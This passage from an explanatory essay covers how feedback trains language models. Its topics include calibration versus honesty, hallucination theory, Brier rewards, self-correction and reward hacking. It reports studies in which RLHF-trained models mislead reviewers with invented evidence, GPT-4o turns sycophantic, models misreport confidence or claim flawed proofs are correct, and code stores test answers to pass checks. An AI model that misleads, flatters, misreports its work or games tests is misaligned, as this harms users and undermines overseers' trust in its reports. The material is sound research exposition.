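Outcomes also help less with these questions. If one party wins the election, nobody finds out what the stock market would have done if that party had lost. Records of many elections could show how often crashes followed each party's victories, but voters may choose a party because the economy is already in trouble. As in the prize-or-frog game, a model could then accurately forecast what follows a victory and still be wrong about what the victory causes.

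## Does outcome feedback make a model honest about what it knows?

Outcome feedback can make a model's probabilities better calibrated, but calibration is different from honesty. A statement is honest if it matches the speaker's own estimate, even if that estimate is badly wrong.

Suppose a model considers 100 scripts, and its internal estimate is that each has a 60% chance of running.

| Internal estimate | Stated chance | Scripts that run | What fails |
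|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60 | Being right |
| 60% | 60% | 100 | Calibration |
| 60% | 100% | 100 | Honesty |

In the first row, the model's best guess for every script is that it will run. That guess is wrong 40 times, but the model describes its uncertainty correctly. In the second, it is honest but too cautious. In the third, it claims a certainty it doesn't have and is right by luck.

A dishonest model can also be calibrated without luck. Suppose a model correctly estimates that half of the scripts have a 90% chance of running and the other half have a 70% chance, but it states 80% for all of them. About 80% of the scripts run, so its statements are calibrated, although it has hidden which scripts are riskier. A proper scoring rule penalises this. The average Brier score is 0.16 if the model states 80% every time and 0.15 if it states its real estimates.

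Honesty is harder to measure than the other two, because a language model doesn't store its estimate as a number that researchers can read directly. They have to infer it from the probabilities the model gives to its answers, from how often it repeats an answer, or from a probe, and these methods can give different results.

### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

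Pretraining shows a model what people wrote, but not false statements labeled as false. Kalai and colleagues argue that this leads models to invent facts even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model trained on thousands of correct birthdays learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" fits that pattern whether or not the date is right.

They make the argument precise by using the model to sort true statements from false ones. Let |*V*| be the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible false ones. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If the model sorts a share *m* wrongly, on a test where half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, then the share of false statements in the text it generates is at least

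2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *δ* is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own output and the share of the real text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. |*V*|/|*E*| is small too, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, so *m* is close to ½ and almost every date it generates is wrong.

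The number of facts that appear only once in a text can be used to estimate how many never appear, a rule that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday mentions are about people whose birthday comes up just once, then about 20% of new questions from the same source will be about people the text doesn't cover. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof subtracts a margin that shrinks as the text grows. With 100 million mentions, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a well-calibrated model.

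This model's probabilities are calibrated, because it gives each possible day for an unknown date a chance of about 1 in 365. But it then picks one day and prints it as a plain statement, so a reader never sees the uncertainty.

Training on outcomes can fix some mistakes that have a different cause. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as chunks of letters, which makes counting difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason by having its answers checked, spelled out the word and found one D. But a model can't work out someone's birthday by reasoning if it has never read the date.

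### When guesses are free

When a model doesn't know someone's birthday, the best answer is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' own tests discourage this answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for it, so on those nine a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. A correct answer earns 1 point below, and "I don't know" earns 0.

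| Chance of being right | Average score if errors are free | Average score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |

If an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. (The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions on ordinary benchmarks. Developers could then check whether a model answers above the threshold and declines below it, without asking it for a probability.

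*Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treated a statement as true only if it appeared in the training documents. A model that learned from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but its proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text does, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to make models less accurate still. They also acknowledge that they count all errors equally, although a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong birthday.

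Their explanation of why models still invent facts after later training is less well supported than their explanation of why models invent facts in the first place. It relies on an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but developers don't have to train a model with the same scores they use to test it.

### Paying for stated confidence

There is experimental evidence, however, that a model becomes overconfident when training doesn't penalize wrong guesses. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer.

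One version of the model received the usual reward in RLVR, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earned as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earned as little as a mistake. Another version also stated a confidence *q*, and its reward included a Brier term:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- wrong answer: −*q*²

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on them |
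|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on whether its answers were correct seems to have reported nearly 100% confidence every time. It got 37% of the questions wrong, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same scores it would get by reporting 100% confidence in every answer.

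Its internal numbers were more informative than its statements. If we pick one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the probabilities it gave to the words of the answer were higher for the right one 72% of the time. Its stated confidence managed only 50%, the same as chance. This looks like a failure of honesty, because the model had information about its own mistakes that its statements left out. With the Brier term, stated confidence picked out the right answer 69% of the time. (In a similar experiment on mathematics, the word probabilities were barely better than chance, so models don't always have this information.)

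Just telling a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less. When Damani and colleagues gave the overconfident model the same instructions as the other model, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The reward needs both of its parts. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. The extra point for being right removes this incentive, so a model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating the true chance that it is right. This is the same reward that Chandak and colleagues first gave their forecasting model, OpenForecaster. The log score wouldn't work in place of the Brier term. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an average reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get 0.

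Even with the Brier term, a model earns little reward for attempting a hard question, so OpenForecaster often answered "Unknown" until its developers added a larger bonus for correct answers. A forecaster is supposed to give its best guess, although "Unknown" may be the most useful answer to a question about someone's birthday.

The improvement also carried over only partly to new kinds of question. Calibration error on the six other tests was 0.21, which is better than 0.46 but still large. When Damani and colleagues collected several answers to the same question, of which only one could be right, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar tests, so the stated confidences couldn't all be accurate reports of one consistent estimate.

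### When approval replaces the outcome

A reference answer determined the reward in these experiments. In RLHF the reward depends on people's approval, so a model can also get a higher reward by making its mistakes harder to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with models of about 7 billion weights. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The story task used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. The programming reward checked only the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried reviewer. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

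| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. On the stories, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the reviewers wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong.

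But the story experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, so the reward couldn't measure whether answers were correct. The model answering the questions saw only short extracts, and about 86–88% of them didn't contain enough information to find the answer, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

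They repeated the training for one of the two story rewards, using a newer model, the full stories and a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task, though they found that about a third of that task's problem descriptions had also been cut short.

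So the original experiment is poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though it is better evidence about the extreme case where whoever gives the reward can see the argument but can't check the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in a real product.

### The agreeable chatbot

OpenAI had this problem on a large scale in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, released on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

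The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it after users in a trial rated it well.

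A thumbs-up is a real event, but it teaches a model what users like rather than how the advice turned out. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up within seconds, a year before the business fails. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the company's own diagnosis, but it fits well with the incentive such feedback creates.

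### Truthful comparisons, false probabilities

Preference training can distort a model's probabilities even if the judge knows what happened and never lies. For example, suppose a robot pushes a cube, which stops after 10 cm on a rough table and 30 cm on a smooth one. The table is rough 60% of the time, and the cube never stops at 20 cm. After each push, the judge sees two of the distances 10, 20 and 30 cm and picks the one closer to the actual distance.

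The judge correctly prefers "20 cm" to "30 cm" when the cube stops at 10 cm, and to "10 cm" when it stops at 30 cm. So "20 cm" wins half of its comparisons even though it never happens. Suppose we now fit probabilities to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, the usual way of fitting a reward model in RLHF. In this formula, an outcome's chance of winning is its probability divided by the sum of the pair's probabilities.

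| Distance | True probability | Probability after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 43% |
| 20 cm | 0% | 33% |
| 30 cm | 40% | 25% |

More comparisons wouldn't help, because these are the numbers that fit the preferences best.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found this effect in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The model predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it must not touch. The researchers calculated the true probabilities of the 12 possible outcomes by running each push under all 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error.

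The model's predictions were accurate at first. After training on a truthful judge's comparisons, the probability it gave to outcomes that never occurred in those runs rose from 0.8% to about 40%. Training on the same comparisons with a different formula, which accounted for the judge's rule, kept that figure below 1%. Training directly on what happened worked equally well. The original formula was therefore at fault, not the judge or the comparisons.

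How much the distortion harmed the robot's decisions depended on which outcomes gained probability. Some were physically impossible accidents, such as a cube that had fallen below the table while still lying on it. Because these counted as hazards, the robot wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. When Shi and colleagues removed the impossible outcomes and trained again, most of the distortion remained but did little harm to these decisions.

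This experiment used one small model in a simulation. Ordinary RLHF also fits the formula to a separate reward model rather than to the probabilities of events. It often penalises a language model for drifting too far from its earlier version, and Shi and colleagues did not try such a penalty. Still, OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts don't show which part of the training was responsible.

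### Reporting what a person would believe

Instead of relying on a model's statements, developers might train a reporter, an extra output that reads the model's internal numbers and answers questions based on them. Suppose a coding assistant's internal numbers track whether a script will crash, and people label 1,000 scripts to train the reporter. Their labels are right for 900 scripts and wrong for the other 100, which look fine but crash on an empty file.

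Training on all 1,000 labels favours a reporter that predicts what a person would believe, for the same reason that RLHF can favour the beliefs of mistaken judges. A developer might therefore keep only the 900 labels that people are sure of. But a reporter that tells the truth and one that predicts people's beliefs would give identical answers on all 900, so the labels can't separate them. The result depends on which reporter is easier for the network to learn. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

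Wen and colleagues found that a probe for detecting bad code can fail in a similar way. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the Wen team's own RLHF-trained model. The probe may have failed because that model contained no signal that its programs were wrong.

A later outcome can distinguish the two reporters. If the developers run the other 100 scripts on empty files, the reporter that predicts people's beliefs will be wrong about every one. Running a random sample of those scripts would be enough to reveal the difference and provide examples for further training.

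But many questions have no later outcome to check an answer against, such as whether a patient who took one drug would have done better on another. The reporter could learn to tell the truth about scripts and still repeat popular opinion on questions like this. And if people or instruments record an outcome wrongly, training rewards the reporter for predicting the incorrect record instead of what happened.

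Outcome feedback also rewards a reporter for being right, even when its answer misreports what the model's internal numbers indicate. Suppose the assistant's internal numbers wrongly indicate that a script will run. An honest reporter would answer "It will run" and lose points when the script crashed, while a reporter that had learned to spot empty-file errors for itself would answer "It will crash" and gain points. A programmer would prefer the second answer, but someone trying to learn why the assistant recommended the script would need the first.

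## How does a model correct an error, and does the correction last?

A model needs evidence of a mistake before it can correct it. Suppose a model writes 100 invoice scripts and 60 of them are right. The model could check each script by rereading it, or a program could run each script on some test files. The approval rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Check | Right scripts approved | Wrong scripts approved | Chance that an approved script is right |
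|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 90% of 60 = 54 | 80% of 40 = 32 | 54/(54 + 32) = 0.63 |
| Running tests | 95% of 60 = 57 | 10% of 40 = 4 | 57/(57 + 4) = 0.93 |

Without any check, the chance that a script is right is 0.6, so rereading adds almost nothing. Both checks approve most of the right scripts, but rereading also approves most of the wrong ones. If a check approves right scripts at a rate *a* and wrong scripts at a rate *b*, it multiplies the odds that an approved script is right by *a*/*b*, which is 1.125 for rereading and 9.5 for the tests. Rereading ten times wouldn't help much if the model overlooked the same mistake each time.

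### Rereading an answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much rereading their own answers helped the models of the time. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, they used the answer key to stop the model as soon as its answer was correct.

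| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of rereading | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Rereading lowered every score. However, GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its common-sense score fell by just four questions. GPT-3.5 did so badly on common sense partly because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking a model to find problems may push it towards one of them.

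Most of GPT-3.5's gain on common sense in the last column could have come from the answer key alone. The test offers five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the options it hadn't yet tried, it would have gained 24.2/4 = 6.05 points in the first round and 18.15/3 = 6.05 in the second, bringing its score to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did better on maths problems when it made separate attempts than when copies of it debated the answer. Debate, using nine responses in all, gave an accuracy of 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%.

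Tools can supply the evidence that rereading lacks. In CRITIC, a method from 2023, a model uses external tools to criticise its answer before revising it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in words, explains that error messages, test results and search results can give a model's criticism a basis outside the model. The model can still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate message. It might see that the invoice script crashed while looking up the first customer, and blame the file's format when the file was empty.

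### When checking is easier than answering

For some problems, a model can get useful evidence without any tool, because checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to make every part of a logical formula true, such as

(A or not B) and (B or C) and (not A or not C).

Setting A and B to true and C to false satisfies the formula, and three checks confirm it. With 30 variables there are over a billion possible settings, but checking one still takes a single pass through the formula.

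Facts can also be easier to check than to produce, because checking only requires recognising the answer, not recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it. So a model that has seen a fact only a few times may be able to reject its own wrong answer.

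In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran a test like Huang's on five recent models, without tools or answer keys. On SAT, a second look removed about two thirds of the errors. Results on other tasks were mixed, as these figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 show. Each figure is a share of all the questions in the test.

| Task | Right at first | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong | Right at the end |
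|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

In the last row, the score rises even though the model changed about three quarters of its right answers (8.5 of 11) to wrong ones. That looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare having the model review its answer with having it answer again from scratch, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

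Checking an answer may be no easier than giving one when both depend on interpreting the same picture. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about medical images, then had each model judge its own answers. The models approved 71% of the wrong ones. Even when the researchers hid who had written each answer, the odds of a model approving a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. At the low end of that range, a model that approved 60% of other models' errors would approve about 78% of its own.

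Even when the models couldn't see their first answers, 79% of their new answers to questions they had got wrong repeated the mistake or were compatible with it. When Jin and colleagues used the models' own verdicts as feedback for five rounds, the models corrected only 1.5–5.9% of their initial errors, depending on the dataset.

The researchers got better results by having the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. Under this check, 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had approved lost that approval, as did 12.1% of the right ones. The check is far from reliable, but it does separate right answers from wrong ones, which looking at the whole image again largely failed to do.

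### Training a model to catch its own errors

Sometimes a model fails to correct a mistake that it can recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's answer)/(share corrected in the user's message).

On average, 14 models without special training in reasoning were 64.5% less likely to correct an error in their own answers than one in a user's message. A model with this blind spot that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of those in its own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, probably because people and models often write "Wait" just before they correct themselves. Such words are rare in ordinary training conversations but common in those from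 reasoning models.

But many of the inserted errors were much simpler than the mistakes models usually make. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and missed, as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest.

Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76% by training on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes. But *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial errors failed to teach self-correction, even when the errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. Both results could be right, since Tsui tested on inserted errors and a model's real mistakes may look different. The systems that learned to drive by imitation had a similar problem until they practised recovering from their own mistakes.

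Reinforcement learning lets a model practice correcting its errors. SCoRe, a 2024 method, uses it to train a model to revise its first attempts. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) similarly gives the model's first answer back to it and rewards successful corrections. Before this training, asking the model to reflect usually made its answers worse. Afterwards, the model was better at correcting real errors, and its first answers improved too.

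Reasoning models that learned from checked answers often write "Wait" and go over their work, but this seldom changes the result. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. Some of the models were trained by reinforcement learning and others by copying a reasoning model. More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Rechecking took up 17–48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

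These figures leave out mistakes that a model corrects before it reaches an answer. If it adds two numbers wrongly and then redoes the line, Kang and colleagues count only the answer that follows. So checking may still contribute a lot to first answers. The study shows only that a reasoning model rarely corrects its answer once it has reached one.

Developers have since begun training models to check their own work. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) found that even advanced reasoning models often struggled to judge their own attempts without a known answer to compare them with, and that adding this task to training helped the model learn faster. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them.

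### Noticing, reporting and repairing

Suppose a coding assistant runs the invoice script on an empty file and the script crashes. The assistant notices the error if it recognises that the script is at fault. It reports the error if it tells the programmer, and repairs the error if it changes the script to handle empty files.

Any of these can happen without the others. If an assistant repairs the script without saying so, the programmer may not know that last month's invoices never went out. An assistant that reports a fault it can't repair is still useful. The most harmful combination is noticing the crash and telling the programmer that everything works.

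Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually scores only the repair. If the reward depends only on whether the script passes its tests, the assistant gets the same reward whatever it claims in its final message.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, saw a related problem in mathematical proofs. When their model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

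reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment).

The table shows the simplest cases, leaving out half marks and assuming that the model gives good reasons for an accurate assessment.

| Proof | Model's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Flawed | 0.76 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 0.24 |
| Flawed | Correct | 0 |

If the model's proof has a chance *q* of being correct, calling it correct adds 0.24*q* to its score on average, and calling it flawed adds 0.24(1 − *q*). The model therefore scores higher by calling the proof flawed whenever *q* is below ½. A correct proof still scores much higher than a flawed one that the model calls flawed, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose. After training, it could usually identify the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete. The scores ultimately come from a checker trained on mathematicians'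 judgements, so this method trains the model to report accurately but is only partly grounded learning.

The model may not have noticed the flaws, so its earlier false claims don't show that it was hiding anything. Damani and colleagues' experiment came closer to distinguishing hiding a mistake from not noticing it, because their overconfident model's word probabilities contained information about its mistakes that its stated confidence left out. A coding agent's log could provide more direct evidence if it contained a failed test followed by a message claiming success, though researchers would still have to rule out that the agent had misread the result.

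### Context, memory and weights

A correction first exists in the conversation, or context. Once the crash message is there, the model can use it in everything it writes next. In one task from *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, the researchers added the attempt and a numerical reward to the context and asked again. The model's success rate improved as this record grew, although its weights never changed. Performance fell when the researchers left out the rewards or kept only a short record, so the improvement wasn't just due to extra attempts. The model scored its own attempts in this task, which is fairly reliable because checking the arithmetic is easy.

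Events in a conversation can change a language model's predictions. After the script crashes on an empty file, the model will give a higher probability to another such crash. Sutton's objection that nothing surprises a language model in use, because it doesn't change when events contradict it, is therefore too strong within a conversation. But in a new conversation, the same model will again predict that the script will work.

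A correction can last longer if it is saved in a memory file. The assistant might save the note "The invoice script crashes on empty files", and its software could add the note to later conversations. Tayal and colleagues describe systems that store raw feedback, general lessons or reusable code. The events have then changed the system but not the model inside it, so deleting the file would undo the lesson.

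Memory also preserves mistakes. If the assistant wrongly blames the customer's computer, every later conversation may start from that diagnosis. A correct note can become misleading after someone repairs the script, and an attacker could plant a false one.

Once a correction is in the weights, the model no longer needs a note about it. But the weights of most released models stay fixed until the next training run, so Sutton is right on this point. The crash surprises the model in his sense only if developers include it in the training data for that run.

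One way to include it is to turn it into a reward, but Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the words of the feedback. They train a model to produce each answer when given both the task and the comment the answer received. Later they give it a new task together with the comment they would like to receive. For an answer *o*, a task *x* and a comment *c*, the trained model's probabilities should approach

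*p*(*o* | *x*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*, *o*).

For example, suppose a model writes a fast script 10% of the time, and reviewers call 80% of fast scripts and 5% of slow ones "efficient". If asked for a script that would earn the comment "efficient", the trained model should write a fast one 64% of the time, or 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045). In early experiments, this method did as well as or better than GRPO. Whether the learning is grounded depends on the source of the comments, which could be a program's output or a reviewer who never ran the script.

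### Training on what users do

A few companies update models from live use. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

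0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so Tab does best by staying silent when the chance is below 25%.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because after an update the old data reflects reactions to a different version. Cursor therefore released a new version, collected users' reactions and trained again, with 1.5 to 2 hours between steps. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the gain came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

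Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company could release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company published no margins of error for these figures.

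An agent that is updated every five hours may still not remember a particular user's correction. Each update draws on billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that training needs very large batches. One report of a crash on an empty file would have almost no effect unless many users had similar problems. For that user, a note in a memory file would be quicker and more reliable.

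Accepting a suggestion is also a form of approval and has some of the weaknesses of a thumbs-up. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that training for a high acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. This measure is closer to an outcome, since programmers often delete code that turns out not to work. However, a script that fails on empty files can stay in use for months if nobody uploads one.

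The way developers collect data can also keep a model from correcting its errors. Cursor at first discarded cases where its Composer model issued an invalid command. Those cases never lowered the model's reward, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

### What a correction can overwrite

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on one task can worsen its performance on another. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, with an error of (*w* − 2)² on an old task and (*w* − 4)² on a new one. Training only on the new task moves *w* from 2 to 4, which raises the old error from 0 to 4. Training equally on both would move *w* to 3, with an error of 1 on each. A large network has billions of weights and can often do both tasks well, but training only on the new task can still damage the old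 skill because the new task's loss doesn't measure it. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old examples or penalising large changes to the model.

Davidson and colleagues saw this kind of forgetting when they taught models invented facts and then trained them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to recall the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to recognise them fell more slowly and levelled off, particularly in the larger models. Skills such as programming, which the experiment didn't test, may fade differently.

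They also tried replacing a fact with a new version, as a developer might do after an election. The models began to give the new answer, but often still answered yes when asked whether the old one was correct. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. This also weakens self-checking. A model that approves the old and new answers at the same rate has an *a*/*b* of 1, so its approval is no evidence for either.

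An update can unintentionally make a model worse, so developers test the updated model before release. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of standard tasks and releases it only if the results show no significant decline. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its coding assistant and evaluates each through automatic tests, trials by its own staff and experiments with users. These tests reveal a lost skill only if they happen to require it.

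## What if the score is not the outcome that was wanted?

Training can respond only to what is measured. If the score differs from the outcome the developers wanted, training favours whatever raises the score.

Suppose developers want a function that sorts any list of numbers. They score each attempt with five tests, each consisting of a list and the sorted version the function should return. A function that sorts correctly passes all five, but so does one that just stores the five expected lists and returns the matching one, even though it is useless for any other list.

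Now suppose 5% of the functions a model writes are of the second kind. The other 95% are genuine attempts, of which 80% work and the rest fail the tests. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each round of training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often it passes, and that the genuine attempts never improve.

| Rounds of training | Pass the five tests | Sort any list |
|---|---|---|
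| 0 | 81% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% |
| 10 | 87% | 54% |
| 20 | 96% | 14% |

The score rises in every row while the share of working functions falls. After *n* rounds, the functions with stored answers make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ) of the total, because they always pass and genuine attempts sometimes don't. In real training the genuine attempts would usually improve too, and if they always passed, storing the answers would have no advantage. So the danger is greatest on tasks that a model can't yet do properly. The model also has to produce the shortcut at least once before training can reinforce it.

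Researchers call this reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a model raising the reward it is trained on while the true objective falls. The paper explains that the problem is hard to study because researchers usually don't have the true reward for each attempt, and could train on it if they did.

### When training widens the gap

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed a gap like this develop. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer medical and science questions, and a second language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met.

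With a weak grader, the share of new medical credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, and the share in science rose from 63% to 75%. The grader's scores kept climbing while the checkers' scores levelled off. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark showed the same problem. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the checkers rejected 15–21% of new medical credits, and this share didn't grow.

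A better grader can't make up for criteria that leave something out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the criteria preferred its answers, while judges who didn't use them preferred the original model's. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise.

These graders gave opinions, so the learning wasn't grounded. Software tests check what a program does, but they can also reward wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much harm this does. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on 250 programming problems with about three tests each and another on the same problems with about 105 tests each, and repeated the comparison with five random starting points.

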